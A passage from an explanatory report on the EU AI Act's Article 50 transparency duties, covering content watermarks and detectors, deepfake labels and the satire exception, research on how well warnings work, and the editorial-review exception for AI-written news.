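| Images, audio and video | Signed metadata and a watermark |
| Text in a file such as a PDF, Word or HTML document | Signed metadata and a watermark, unless the text is very short |
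| Plain text of more than 200 tokens | A watermark |
| Very short plain text | None |
| Output that cannot leave a closed physical product, mainly for giving instructions | One layer is enough |

The same paragraph can therefore need different marks. A watermark is enough if the travel agency copies the text from the chat window, but the provider must also add signed metadata if the chatbot exports it as a PDF.

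Signatories must make best efforts to preserve metadata already present in content that users upload. They must prohibit users from deliberately removing it, and they may not sell or promote tools for circumventing marks. They must test their marks and detectors before releasing a system and regularly afterwards. The listed ordinary changes include compression, screenshots, cropping, paraphrasing, translation, and printing and scanning.

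Signatories must show "low error rates", but the Code sets no figure. Until recognised benchmarks exist, each company may use its own tests, which authorities can review. Two providers could report good results for watermarks of very different quality. In April, WITNESS (2026), a human rights organisation that works with video, asked for stronger public reporting rules. The final version lets authorities request a signatory's documentation but does not require the signatory to publish its test results.

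The independent experts published their first draft on 17 December 2025, according to the law firm Cooley. It already recommended several layers of marking. A summary of the draft Code on Mondaq, a legal commentary website, describes fingerprinting or logging as an option where metadata and watermarks are unreliable, as with text. The final text is stricter because it requires a watermark in plain text above the limit and does not accept a log instead.

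In the second draft, which the European Commission (2026) published in March, the chairs still listed the technical details of interoperability among the open points. The final version has a staged timetable. WITNESS had objected that the second draft addressed privacy for watermarks and logs but not for signed metadata, the most widely used technique. The experts appear to have answered part of this criticism. The final text encourages signatories to leave sensitive information out of the metadata, and any personal data they do include must comply with EU law.

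The Code became final on 10 June 2026 (European Commission, *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content*, 2026). The Commission and the AI Board completed their formal assessment of it later, probably in the second half of July, since DLA Piper still described the assessment as outstanding on 16 July. Providers therefore had less than two months to study the final text before the marking duty began, and perhaps less than two weeks' notice that following it would count as an adequate way to show compliance.

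The European Commission warns that if a provider does not sign, different market surveillance authorities will assess its measures individually. The provider might therefore have to defend the same watermark in several countries.

### Who can read the marks

Suppose the friend wants to know whether the lighthouse picture is real. Under the Code, the provider must offer an online detector, downloadable detection software, or a public specification that others can use to build a detector. The detector must be free and open to the general public, because they may see the picture. A provider with fewer than a million monthly users may charge someone who makes a very large number of requests, but regulators, journalists, fact-checkers, researchers and civil society organisations always have free access.

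The provider must state whether the result comes from metadata, a watermark or another technique. It must delete the uploaded picture immediately after the check and may not use it for other purposes. If it replaces its detector, the new one must also recognise older marks. A provider that closes down without a replacement must hand its detector to the authorities so that old pictures remain traceable.

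The friend may find the paragraph harder to check. The Code lets providers restrict detectors for plain text to verified experts until the technology becomes more reliable, but those experts must at least have a detector. Southern (2026), in *Anthropic To Mark Claude Text & Files Under EU AI Act Code*, noted on 11 August that Anthropic had not yet published its detection tools. In November, most people still could not test a text for Claude's watermark, according to Stellman (2026), in *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)*.

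*Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark* (Ball, 2026) calls the result "Machine-Only Transparency". Ball points out that someone who receives a marked image in a group chat learns nothing from the mark. Article 50(5) requires clear information at the latest on first exposure. An ordinary reader would take this to mean when the picture appears, but in its guidelines the Commission interprets it as the moment a person decides to check the picture and opens the detector.

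That interpretation makes the rule workable, since otherwise every invisible mark would need a visible notice. It also leaves the checking to people who already suspect that the content is AI-generated. Platforms could make this easier by reading the marks automatically and displaying the result. The Commission encourages platforms to preserve marks and help users identify them, but Article 50(2) does not require this of a platform that merely hosts the content.

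There is good reason to limit access to text detectors. Someone with unlimited access could test a text repeatedly and learn how to deceive the system, and inexperienced users might trust an uncertain result too much. But if only the provider and a few experts can check a text, outsiders will find it hard to judge how often the watermark fails, so the Code's guarantee of access for independent researchers is important.

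Finding the right detector is a further problem. The friend does not know which company's generator made the picture and may have to try several tools. Signatories have until 2 February 2027 to implement at least one of the following:

- a common way to send a query to the right provider's detector;
- a public signpost in the content that shows which detector to use;
- a shared detector that other signatories can join;
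- another solution that works comparably well.

Until then, marks from two providers can each work well on their own while a reader has no convenient way to check both.

### Open-weight models

Marking is hardest to guarantee when a developer publishes a model's weights. The provider of an online image generator controls the software that adds the watermark, but if the travel agency downloads an open model and runs it on its own computer, the agency controls that software.

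Open-source AI systems are not exempt from Article 50, but the Commission distinguishes a system from a model published as a component. A developer that releases only the weights does not have to build in marking under Article 50, but a company that builds an image generator on those weights and offers it in the EU does. The Commission encourages model developers to build in marking anyway. For a model with systemic risk, it says that marking may also be one of the provider's measures to reduce that risk.

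Under the Code, an open-source provider can also advise against removing metadata in its documentation, without contractually banning users from doing so. It does not have to guarantee that a signing key stays secret where local use makes this impossible. WITNESS wanted stronger rules for open-weight models. This is a reasonable position, because people who want to spread unmarked images can choose the model with the weakest safeguards, and an effective duty for closed services may just lead them to switch tools.

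Developers of open models can answer that they should not have to promise something they cannot control. *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs* (Gloaguen et al., 2025) tested existing methods for building watermarks into the weights of language models and found that none reliably survived common changes such as additional training. A strict duty could therefore prevent open releases without producing marks that last. It would also affect universities and small companies that adapt open models for legitimate purposes.

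The case for a built-in mark is stronger for images than for text. The Stable Signature embeds the watermark in part of the image model, so the user need not run a separate marking step. The mark would remain in many pictures from people who never try to remove it, including the travel agency's. For text, the "technically feasible" condition will probably excuse more until researchers find a durable method. Neither technique would stop a capable user from altering the model, so a missing mark never proves that a person made the picture or text.

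### What changed on 2 December 2026

Ball notes that the transition period for existing generators, which ran until 2 December, covered most of the chatbots and image generators people had used that summer. If the travel agency made its lighthouse picture with one of them in October, the provider did not yet have to mark the picture, but would have had to if the same system had generated it on 3 December.

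In *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, Anthropic promised to mark the output of every model it launched in the EU from 2 August. It was also working to extend marking to older models during the transition, CyberInsider reported. The legal deadline depends on when a provider placed the system, rather than the model, on the market, so it could be unclear which date applied to a new model in an old chatbot. Anthropic avoided that question by marking new models immediately. It applies the marks worldwide because, according to Every, it says it cannot reliably limit them to Europe.

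The change on 2 December was mainly legal, in that an authority can now treat missing marks on an older generator's new output as a breach. 凤凰网科技's *欧盟AI法案内容标记义务12月2日生效，未标记最高罚全球营收3%* (2026), a Chinese news report, corrects earlier claims that the maximum fine for missing marks is 7% of turnover, when it is 3%. The 7% maximum applies to the new bans on certain sexual images, which took effect the same day. Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026) gives the same two limits.

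According to 凤凰网科技, EU-wide standards for marking and detailed rules for interoperable detection were still in preparation when the deadline arrived on 2 December. Providers therefore had to choose their marks before the standards were ready and may have to adapt them later. AI-generated pictures and texts from before the deadline will continue to circulate without marks, often beside newer, marked ones, so it will take years before a missing mark becomes even modest evidence that a picture is authentic.

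## Deepfake labels: a synthetic executive, an advertisement and a satire

A camping equipment company makes a video for its staff in which a realistic avatar of its chief executive thanks them for a good year. She approved the script but was not filmed. The company also advertises a tent using an AI-generated picture that makes it look roomier than it is. A television comedy show uses AI to make a video of a real finance minister feeding banknotes into a shredder and calling this the new budget.

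The marks that providers add to such material are for software to read. Under the first part of Article 50(4), a deployer that uses AI to make a deepfake must tell viewers, in a way they can see or hear, that the content is artificial.

### The four criteria

Article 3(60) defines a deepfake as AI-generated or AI-altered image, audio or video content that resembles an existing person, object, place, entity or event and "would falsely appear to a person to be authentic or truthful". In the Article 50 guidelines, the European Commission divides this definition into four criteria, and content must meet all four to count as a deepfake.

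| Item | Close resemblance? | Existing subject? | Kind of subject | False appearance? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avatar of the chief executive | Yes, her face and voice | Yes | Person | Yes, she seems to have recorded the message |
| Picture of the tent | Yes, recognisably this model | Yes | Object | Yes, it looks like a photograph and exaggerates the space |
| Video of the minister | Yes, his face and voice | Yes | Person and event | Depends on how realistic it is and where it appears |
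| Sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower | Yes, for the tower | No, for the sphinx | Creature and place | No |

The last row is the Commission's example of content that is not a deepfake. The tower is real and the picture may look like a photograph, but a flying sphinx is biologically impossible and nobody is likely to think it is real. A picture of the tower on fire would probably need a label, because a fire could happen.

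The Commission interprets "existing" broadly, to include anything that could plausibly exist or have existed. If the tent advertisement also showed an invented family on holiday, they would meet this criterion despite resembling no particular people, because such a family could exist. CMS likewise advises companies to label advertisements that feature a realistic synthetic influencer. The Commission's reading helps prevent deception, but it stretches the Act's wording. A company could reasonably argue in court that somebody who never existed is not an "existing person".

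The fourth criterion is met if content gives a false impression of being either authentic or truthful. Everything the avatar says may be true, but the video is not authentic because the chief executive did not record it. The Commission gives a nearly identical case, an avatar congratulating employees, as an example of a deepfake. The video therefore needs a label even though only staff will see it. The audience's expectations count, so the company could argue that everyone there knows she uses an avatar. But new employees may not know, and adding a label is easier than proving what the whole staff expected.

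The Commission's test is strict for the tent advertisement. A generated product image can be a deepfake if it misleads people by making the product look "more appealing" than in real life. The company could place a real photograph of the tent in front of an AI-generated mountain without a label, as long as the picture did not mislead buyers about the tent itself. It could also correct the colours without a label. Article 50(4) would not apply if a photographer made the tent look bigger with a wide-angle lens.

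Labelling a misleading advertisement as AI-generated does not make it lawful. Consumer law still applies, and a buyer cannot learn from the label that the tent barely fits two people. Nor does a label make more serious harms lawful, such as the non-consensual sexual images covered by the new bans.

### Intent, audience and the invisible mark

The company has to label the avatar even though it did not want to deceive its staff. The Commission's test is objective and depends on how the content appears, not on why someone made it. If only deployers who meant to deceive had to add labels, the duty would apply mainly to people who would ignore it, and an authority would have to prove intent in every case.

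The test also differs from the one for chatbots, which depends on what would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. For deepfakes, the deployer has to consider everyone it can reasonably expect to see the content. If the tent advertisement is likely to reach children or older people, the picture may count as a deepfake even if only some of them would take it for a photograph. The Act's words "to a person" give this interpretation some support.

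A deployer does not have to consider every possible viewer. If the company shows the avatar only in its staff newsletter, it need not assume that the general public will see it.

The company cannot rely on the avatar provider's watermark already in the video, because staff would need a detector to find it. The Commission says people must be able to perceive a label without special tools or extra steps. The watermark is still useful if someone later copies the video and removes the label.

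### Who does not have to label

Suppose a fan of the comedy show makes his own video of the minister and posts it on social media for fun. His use is purely personal, so he is not a deployer and does not have to label it. If he regularly earns money from such videos, the activity is professional and he has to label them.

Garina (2026), in *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained*, understood the May draft of the guidelines to mean that individuals might have to disclose deepfakes on matters of public interest. The final version excludes personal deepfakes on social media, with no exception for matters of public interest. A convincing fake of a politician, made by a volunteer at home the week before an election, could therefore go unlabelled under the AI Act, while an avatar thanking employees needs a label despite being far less likely to cause harm. Other laws, such as those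 on data protection or defamation, may still apply to the volunteer.

The platform that hosts the fan's video is not a deployer either. The Digital Services Act does require very large platforms to reduce systemic risks, and one possible measure is to mark deceptive images, audio and video prominently, whether or not AI produced them. If a platform offers a labelling tool, the comedy show can use it to meet its duty there, but the show remains responsible for the result.

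If an advertising agency decides for itself how to use AI, the agency is the deployer, not the tent company that hired it. The company would have a weaker argument that it is not a deployer if it told the agency to generate the tent instead of photographing it, because it would then have helped make that decision. The company also cannot avoid the labelling duty by hiring a freelancer who follows its instructions.

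### The lighter duty for satire and art

The comedy show probably qualifies for a special rule. If a deepfake is part of an evidently artistic, creative, satirical, fictional or similar work, the deployer must still disclose it but may do so in a way that does not spoil the work. Films with digitally rejuvenated actors and music that imitates a living artist's style can also qualify.

The Commission interprets "evidently" strictly. It considers the work's style, where people encounter it and what they expect there. Irony and exaggeration help to identify satire, as does an appearance on a well-known comedy programme. If a work is both informative and creative, the informative side takes precedence. A news programme that used the shredder video to illustrate a report on the budget would therefore need an ordinary label. Purely commercial content doesn't qualify for the lighter rule either,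 so the tent company cannot use it just because a designer made creative choices.

A video that everyone recognises as satire can probably still falsely appear authentic, and so be a deepfake, because viewers may misunderstand how the footage was made. They may understand that the minister is not really shredding money but believe that he agreed to appear in the sketch. If the video is so absurd that nobody could believe even that, it is closer to the sphinx and may need no label.

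It is also unclear what a suitable disclosure looks like, and Garina notes that there is no detailed guidance. The show could display a short notice in the opening titles or beside the video. A notice in the closing credits would probably come too late, since viewers should be informed by the time they first see the deepfake.

The more serious objection is that satire may stop being evident once someone reposts it. On the comedy show's page, the logo, the other sketches and the audience's expectations make the joke clear. Most of those clues disappear if someone posts only the ten seconds in which the minister defends his budget, without a caption. The person who reposts the clip did not use the AI system, so they are not a deployer with a duty to replace a missing label.

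Supporters of the lighter rule can reply that a satirist should not be responsible for everything strangers do with a joke. A large warning across the minister's face could ruin the sketch, and political satire has strong protection under freedom of expression. Under the guidelines, deployers also need not consider further distribution beyond the audience they can reasonably foresee.

This reply is convincing for a sketch in a theatre or on a subscription service, but weaker for a clip on an open social network, where the comedy show hopes that people will share it. An authority could argue that people who see the clip out of context are part of the foreseeable audience, so the satire was never evident to the whole audience. The show can reduce this risk by putting a small, permanent label in a corner of the picture. The label would not spoil most sketches, although someone could still crop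 it out.

### The Commission's icons and where they go

The second section of the Transparency Code contains the commitments on labels. According to the law firm Slaughter and May, signatories must use the EU's AI icon or an equivalent. The icons are optional under the Act itself, and companies outside the Code may use them too. There are three versions, with the following uses according to the European Commission:

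- The basic "AI" icon is for any deepfake made with the help of AI, especially where the deployer adds its own explanation.
- "AI GENERATED" is for content that AI produced entirely, with no human contribution apart from prompting.
- "AI MODIFIED" is for existing human-made content that someone has partly changed with AI, such as a photograph with a politician's face swapped in.

The tent company could use "AI GENERATED" if the whole picture came from a prompt, or "AI MODIFIED" if it had enlarged the tent in a real photograph. The avatar is harder to classify because a person wrote and approved the script, so the basic icon with the words "image and voice generated with AI" would be more accurate. In the Commission's user tests, the basic icon performed better on every measure when text accompanied it, though the Commission's icon page gives no figures.

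The icon must be clearly visible when a person first encounters the content, and nothing may cover it. Signatories normally embed it in the image or video so that it survives downloading and resharing, unless an equivalent solution is available, such as a label in the platform's interface. Creative works are exempt from embedding. This protects the work but worsens the reposting problem, because copies of the minister's video won't include a label that was displayed beside it.

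Signatories must place the label where people will notice it immediately under normal conditions, according to Munch (2026), in *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, a summary for the European Audiovisual Observatory. Someone who scrolls to the tent picture on social media should see the label at once, while a video should carry it from the start. A podcast's label has to be audible, such as a spoken notice. Under the guidelines, a notice at the beginning is not enough if a deployer can foresee that people will join a programme halfway through, and later notices should follow where possible.

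Signatories also need internal procedures for labelling. The law firm Philip Lee adds that they must review well-founded reports of missing or wrong labels and correct mistakes without undue delay. The Code allows industries to develop more detailed practices, as long as these are public and consistent with its rules. Advertisers could use such practices to agree on when a flattering product image counts as a deepfake.

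### Whether a warned viewer is still influenced

*The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (Clark and Lewandowsky, 2026) tested whether people disregard a deepfake when they know it is one. In two experiments, American participants watched a secretly filmed local official admit to taking a bribe. In a third, British participants watched a vegan influencer confess to eating meat. Both people were fictional. Some participants first read a warning that this particular video "has been identified and flagged as a deepfake video". A control group in the first two experiments saw a version in which noise covered the confession.

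The table gives the share of participants who believed the person was guilty and based this at least partly on the video.

| Experiment | Deepfake, no warning | Deepfake, specific warning | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: bribe (175 people) | Not tested | 53% | 12% |
| 2: bribe (275 people) | 86% | 47% | 10% |
| 3: eating meat (223 people) | 88% | 56% | Not tested |

The warning helped considerably, but about half of the warned viewers still relied on the confession. Some of them may not have believed the warning, so Clark and Lewandowsky looked separately at warned participants who said afterwards that the video was a deepfake. Between 45% and 54% of them still used it to conclude that the person was guilty.

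These results need some caution because the groups were small, with only 34 people in the warned deepfake group of the second experiment. Participants also knew the official only from a short introduction and the video, whereas employees watching an avatar of their own chief executive, or voters watching a well-known minister, have other knowledge to draw on. Some participants may have treated the confession as part of the story they had to judge, and the researchers accept that they cannot rule this out.

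A follow-up with larger groups reached a similar result. Spearing, Norgard and colleagues (2026), in *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, ran two experiments with 1,250 British participants each. Participants read about a hit-and-run accident, and most then watched a deepfake podcast interview in which a witness named a local politician as the driver. A control group read only the background. A deepfake warning reduced belief in the politician's guilt, but warned viewers still rated him as significantly more guilty than the control group did.

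In the second experiment, some participants also heard that the witness sought publicity and had fraud convictions. Together, the warning and this information removed only about half of the deepfake's effect, compared with an unwarned group that heard the witness was a respected doctor. Spearing and colleagues suggest that people find it hard to give up an accusation when nobody offers another explanation of what happened. If so, a label on a fake accusation would work better with a correction that gives the real facts.

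The psychology news site PsyPost describes a study in the United States and the Netherlands that used altered videos of two real politicians, Nancy Pelosi and the Dutch Christian Democrat Sybrand Buma. In the American video, Pelosi appeared to sympathise with the people who had stormed the US Capitol. The deepfakes damaged the politicians' reputations even when viewers realised they were fake. The comedy show's deepfake may therefore make the minister look worse even if it is honestly labelled.

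### Whether viewers notice and believe labels

In both sets of experiments, participants saw the warning by itself before the video. Spearing and colleagues kept it on screen for at least five seconds and told participants that the content was "likely to be false". An icon in the corner of a busy social media feed is easier to miss and gives less information. The Transparency Code deliberately limits the label to the content's origin, not its trustworthiness. That is sensible for the chief executive's avatar, whose message is true, but it probably makes the label less effective against a malicious fake.

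Viewers also do not always believe a warning they have seen. In Clark and Lewandowsky's three experiments, between 60% and 82% of people who received a specific warning before a deepfake thought the video was fake. When asked why, most of them mentioned something in the video, such as visual defects, and only a minority mentioned the warning. As generators improve, viewers will find fewer defects to confirm that a label is correct.

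*EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) found that a label's placement changed how viewers divided their attention between the label and a face. A more prominent icon may therefore be easier to notice but distract more from the content, which is a drawback for a film or a sketch.

Deployers have a commercial reason to keep labels small. *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026), a study of labelling on social media, cites research that found people engaged less with content labelled as AI, although other work found little effect. It also reports that users generally like AI labels but are often confused about what they mean. The tent company may fear that buyers will take "AI GENERATED" to mean that the tent is fake, but it could avoid the problem by using an accurate photograph.

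### What labels do to everything else

If people get used to labels on fakes, they may assume that anything without a label is real. Researchers call this the implied truth effect. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) describes an experiment in which labels reduced belief in false claims illustrated with AI-generated images. But participants also became more willing to believe false claims illustrated with human-made images, and more sceptical of true claims illustrated with labelled AI images.

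That is a serious problem for Article 50(4), because many misleading images will have no label. Private individuals are exempt, fraudsters will ignore the duty, and an old photograph with a false caption is not a deepfake. The evidence is mixed, however, and Spearing and colleagues point to other studies in which warnings about AI reduced trust in true and false information alike. Their own participants saw only one deepfake each, so the experiments cannot show how a label on one video affects viewers' response to the next in a feed.

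A wrong label can also do damage. Clark and Lewandowsky showed their deepfake warning before a real video of the official's confession, and the share of participants who believed he was guilty because of the video fell from 90% to 66%. In the influencer experiment, it fell only from 83% to 79%. A politician caught on a genuine recording could benefit from the same doubt by calling it a deepfake, a tactic known as the "liar's dividend".

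General warnings carry a similar risk. When Clark and Lewandowsky reminded participants that deepfakes exist, participants were no more likely to think the video was fake, but they became less certain of the official's guilt even when the video was real. The researchers therefore advise against such warnings. A platform that labelled every video "content may be AI-generated" would not have to check each one, but it would make viewers doubt genuine recordings too.

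*EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* argues for labelling human-made content as well as AI content. Viewers might then be less likely to assume that unlabelled content is real, since a missing label would mean only that nobody had vouched for the picture. Article 50 does not require labels on human-made content, and they would be useful only if forgers could not easily copy them. A news photographer could support such a label with signed metadata from the camera, but many people who film something important on an old phone could not.

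## AI-written news and other text on matters of public interest

Suppose a town council votes to close a public swimming pool in 2028, and the local newspaper's website uses AI to put a three-sentence summary above a reporter's article about the decision. Under the second part of Article 50(4), the summary needs a visible label unless the newspaper qualifies for an exception.

The transparency duty covers AI-generated or AI-altered text published "with the purpose of informing the public on matters of public interest". It falls on the deployer, such as a newspaper. The European Commission's Article 50 guidelines give the example of an AI-generated summary of an article about a council decision.

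### Whether the summary falls under the duty

Text counts as published if a fairly large, indefinite number of unrelated people can read it, even if they have to pay. The newspaper's website meets this test, but a letter to one resident, a page on the newspaper's internal network or a message in a small private group would not.

The text must also be published to inform the public, which means communicating knowledge, opinions or facts. A three-sentence account of the vote does this, and so would an AI-written editorial against the closure, but a "Read more" button does not.

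The Commission defines matters of public interest broadly. They can be local, and they include politics, public services, justice, health, the environment, consumer safety and any economic, scientific or cultural development that people may want to debate. The closure of a public pool clearly qualifies, and so would a story about who pays for a football stadium, though a match result might not.

If a reader asks a newspaper's chatbot what a council decided, and only that reader sees the answer, the Commission does not consider the answer published. It therefore needs no label under Article 50(4), although the chatbot must still identify itself as AI. The labelling duty would apply if the newspaper saved the answer and showed it to everyone. This leaves a gap, because a chatbot can give thousands of readers slightly different summaries of the same decision, all with the same mistake, and no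 editor has to check any of them.

### Human review or editorial control

The newspaper can leave out the label if a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for publishing the summary and the summary has undergone human review or editorial control.

Human review means that someone with relevant knowledge and professional judgement deliberately examines the substance of the text. Fact-checking is the minimum. If the AI wrongly wrote that the pool will close this year, an editor who compares the summary with the article will notice, while one who only corrects the grammar may not. Editorial control means that a responsible editor or editorial body can approve, change or reject the text for reasons of substance, and does so in practice. A written editorial policy, a quick approval or a check by a second AI system is not enough.

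| What happens to the summary | Label needed? |
|---|---|
| The website publishes it and no editor reads it | Yes |
| An editor corrects only the grammar | Yes |
| An editor checks the facts and approves it, and the publisher is responsible | No |
| An editor approves it, and AI then rewrites it | Yes |
| A chatbot shows it only to the reader who asked | No |

The Commission is not entirely clear about small changes made by AI after an editor has approved a text. It says that a text counts as AI-generated or altered if AI modifies or reformulates it after approval, which would mean a label or a new review. But it also says that the labelling exception lapses after a "substantive" intervention, so automatic correction of a typing error should require neither. A tool that shortens a summary for mobile phones could change its meaning, so an editor would have to check the new version for the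 exception to apply again.

Providers do not have to put a machine-readable mark on translations, but the Commission lists AI translations reviewed by a person among the texts that qualify for the exception to labelling. This implies that an unreviewed translation needs a label. A newspaper that automatically publishes AI translations of its articles in five languages would have to review each translation or label it.

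The Commission says that media companies may rely on their existing editorial processes, but it rules out cursory approval. At many newspapers, those processes may allow an experienced editor to approve a short item after a quick look, so a newspaper cannot safely assume that its usual practice is enough. It takes less risk if an editor checks each summary against the article. Publishers could argue that the Commission demands too much, because the Act requires "a process" of review or control and the Commission itself accepts existing ones.

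### Who answers for the text

Editorial responsibility means ultimate legal responsibility for the publication, including the review. An individual, an editorial board or the publishing company can hold it.

The Commission also says that the name and contact details of whoever is responsible should be public and easy to find, for instance in a website's legal information. The law does not appear to require this, according to *AI transparency in European news media* (2026), a project description by the Media and Journalism Research Center, a nonprofit that studies media ownership. That reading is fair, because Article 50(4) requires only that somebody hold editorial responsibility. The difference matters more to an anonymous news site, which would have to persuade an authority that somebody is responsible for what it publishes, than to a newspaper that already names its publisher.

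If the newspaper doesn't qualify for the exception, it has to disclose that AI generated or altered the text. According to PPC Land (2026), the label under the Transparency Code goes at the top of the text, near the headline, or in the colophon (the notice that identifies the publisher). On a website, the top is the safer choice because the Commission expects readers to be told when they start reading.

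### Company reports, public warnings and self-published books

The duty also covers organisations outside the press, many of which have no editors. The Commission's examples include a report with investor information on the website of a company listed on a stock exchange. If AI has altered the report, the company must label it or have qualified staff, such as its compliance department, review the substance.

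A weather service that uses AI to write storm warnings for social media can either label them as AI-generated or have a responsible official approve each one before publication. When minutes matter, the service may do better to publish immediately with a label. Police warnings about a terrorist threat need neither a label nor a review if the law authorises this use of AI to prevent crime.

Someone who sells an AI-generated book about climate change through an online shop must label it if no competent person has reviewed it. The shop does not have to review the book, and its decision to accept the book does not count as a review. An AI-generated fantasy novel needs no label under this rule because it does not inform the public about a matter of public interest.

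Advertisements and product descriptions are generally outside the labelling duty unless they make claims about subjects such as health, consumer safety or sustainability. A camping equipment company could use AI to describe its tent as "cosy" without labelling the text. If the AI also called the fabric environmentally friendly, the company would need to check that claim or label the text.

### What publishers, broadcasters and unions wanted

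In a statement for World Press Freedom Day, EMMA and ENPA (2025), which represent European magazine and newspaper publishers, said that people must be able to distinguish professional journalism from synthetic content. But they wanted editorial teams to remain free to use AI if a person had reviewed the final product and somebody was legally or editorially responsible for it. The Act's exception meets this request for text, although the Commission's standard of review may be stricter than some publishers expected.

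Broadcasters worried that too many labels would damage trust in reliable media. ACT, which represents commercial television companies, and seven other associations made this argument in their June *Joint Letter To EVP Virkkunen AI Labelling and Transparency Guidelines* (2026). They pointed out that their members already work under strict standards and human editorial responsibility. The European Broadcasting Union, which also signed the letter, warned in its *European media call on the Commission to refrain from unhelpful labelling obligations* (2026) that if warnings appear everywhere, "people will stop noticing them". ACT adds in its *AI Principles for Audiovisual Media Services* that commercial broadcasters are fully liable for their content whether or not they used AI.

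The letter was mainly about deepfakes, for which the Act has no editorial exception. A broadcaster must label a realistic AI-generated scene of the council meeting even if its editors have checked every detail, while an equally well-checked written report needs no label. The difference is justified because viewers may mistake even an accurate scene for a recording of the actual meeting. Readers do not normally make that mistake with a written summary.

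The Swedish Union of Journalists and the Norwegian Union of Journalists were concerned that the state might start to supervise editorial decisions. The first draft of the Transparency Code would have required organisations that relied on the exception to identify their editor-in-chief, describe their checks, record the date of approval and keep a reference to the final text. In *Safeguarding Editorial Independence in the AI Act* (2026), the unions called this an unacceptable documentation duty that could lead to indirect government oversight. They wanted authorities to presume that certain legally responsible media outlets exercise editorial control.

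The unions got part of what they asked for. According to Munch, media companies that sign the final Code may rely on their existing review procedures and professional standards, and the Commission takes the same approach in its guidelines. But the Commission did not adopt the presumption, and authorities may still ask deployers about their labelling practices. A newspaper without records would struggle to show that an editor had checked a particular summary. So the unions' concern is still reasonable, particularly in a country where the government has influence over the supervisory authority.

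The European Media Freedom Act, the EU's 2024 law on media services, may also affect how outlets use the exception. Its Article 18 lets media companies declare to very large online platforms that they exercise human review or editorial control over AI-generated content. The law firm Taylor Wessing argues in *The DSA, the EMFA and the AI content conundrum* that a company making this declaration effectively also claims the AI Act exception. However, the exception requires that somebody reviewed the particular article, which a general declaration cannot prove.

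### What readers can find out

*AI-generated journalism*, an academic article, argued that Article 50 left many uncertainties and might do too little to protect news readers from manipulation. It called for more detailed requirements. The Commission has since resolved some of the uncertainty by explaining what counts as review, but a newspaper still does not have to disclose that AI wrote an entire article if an editor has properly reviewed it.

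Outsiders also cannot easily verify that a review took place. The Media and Journalism Research Center notes that an article without a label may be the work of a person, fall outside the rule or qualify for the exception. A watermark could help show that AI wrote the text, but not whether an editor checked it. A reader can complain to a national authority, which can then ask the newspaper for an explanation, but the reader will rarely have evidence unless the article contains an obvious mistake.

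The Center is studying how news organisations apply the rule, starting with a few outlets in Hungary, Romania and Germany. It records what they publish about their use of AI and asks what they do before publication. It does not use AI detectors, which it considers unreliable, or judge whether an outlet complies. It planned to publish a first report in November 2026 and a wider comparison in 2027. The study could show whether newsrooms' internal practice matches what they tell readers, though it will rely on the newsrooms' own descriptions of that practice.

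The critics are right that the exception could leave much AI-assisted news unlabelled, especially at outlets with careful editors. But if everything were labelled, readers would see the same notice on an article that AI wrote and on one where it only suggested a clearer sentence. The exception makes sense if the main danger is unchecked text, but it is less satisfactory for readers who want to know how a newspaper uses AI even when editors have checked the text.

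### How much news AI writes

The best recent measurement of AI use in news comes from the United States. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (Russell, Karpinska and colleagues, 2025) examined 186,507 articles that 1,528 newspapers published online between June and September 2025. Pangram, a commercial AI detector, classified 5.2% of them as AI-generated and another 3.9% as a mixture of human and AI writing.

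| Articles from summer 2025 | Share with detected AI use |
|---|---|
| All newspapers | 9.1% |
| Newspapers with a circulation above 100,000 | 1.7% |
| Newspapers with a smaller circulation | 9.3% |
| Articles in English | 8.0% |
| Articles in other languages | 31.0% |
| News in three leading national newspapers | 0.7% |
| Opinion articles in the same three newspapers | 4.6% |

The three national newspapers are the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the *Wall Street Journal*. Much of the AI use in their opinion pages came from guest authors, such as politicians and executives. An editor who checks a guest's facts may not know that AI wrote the article. A European newspaper in the same position would therefore need to ask its contributors whether they used AI, or review every article thoroughly enough to qualify for the exception.

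Two members of the research team developed Pangram, which is a reason for some caution, but false alarms are unlikely to explain the overall result. Pangram flagged five of 5,029 opinion articles published before December 2022, when few people had access to AI writing tools. At that rate, it would wrongly flag about 190 of the 186,507 newer articles, but it flagged about 17,000. It is less reliable at estimating how much of a particular article AI wrote, and a second detector gave the same result for only 78% of a sample of flagged articles.

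Russell and colleagues examined 200 flagged articles, each from a different newspaper, and found that only seven disclosed the use of AI. Of the 200 newspapers, 186 had no public policy on AI, twelve allowed its use and two prohibited it.

The researchers also fact-checked 100 articles that the detector classified as AI-generated and 100 that it classified as human-written. They found at least one invented or false claim, such as a made-up quotation or a wrong statistic, in 41% of the AI-generated articles and 5% of the others. The 41% rate suggests that many newspapers were not doing the fact-checking that the EU exception requires, although editors can miss mistakes in articles they do check.

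These figures cannot show how many European newspapers break the rule, because the articles are American and appeared a year before the duty began, and some of the unlabelled ones would have qualified for the exception. The higher AI use at small newspapers may still be relevant to Europe, because an outlet with few staff has more reason to use AI and fewer people to check its output.

### Whether labels reduce trust

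Publishers have some evidence that an AI label can reduce readers' trust. A 2026 meta-analysis of 31 studies by Kim, Lee and Park found a small but statistically significant drop in credibility when news carried an AI label instead of a human one. The drop was larger when a person had actually written the article, so poor AI writing is unlikely to be the main explanation.

Readers who see an AI label may assume that AI did everything. The Decoder's *People distrust headlines labeled as AI generated* describes experiments in which a label made headlines less credible even when they were true or a person had written them. In a further experiment, the researchers told some participants that AI had only improved the style, and the scepticism disappeared. Florida State University's *New Research on the Effects of AI Disclosure on Perception of News* similarly reports that people found "AI-generated"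 messages less credible than "AI-assisted" ones. These findings support the publishers' argument that a general AI label can stigmatise work in which AI played only a small part.

More detailed disclosures do not necessarily solve the problem. For *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026), Prajod, Cools and colleagues asked 40 people in a Dutch laboratory to read political and lifestyle news from a fictional outlet. Some articles had no disclosure, and some had one line, such as "This article was largely generated with the help of an AI tool". Others had a paragraph describing what the AI had done, with a note that a person had reviewed the article and an address for reporting errors.

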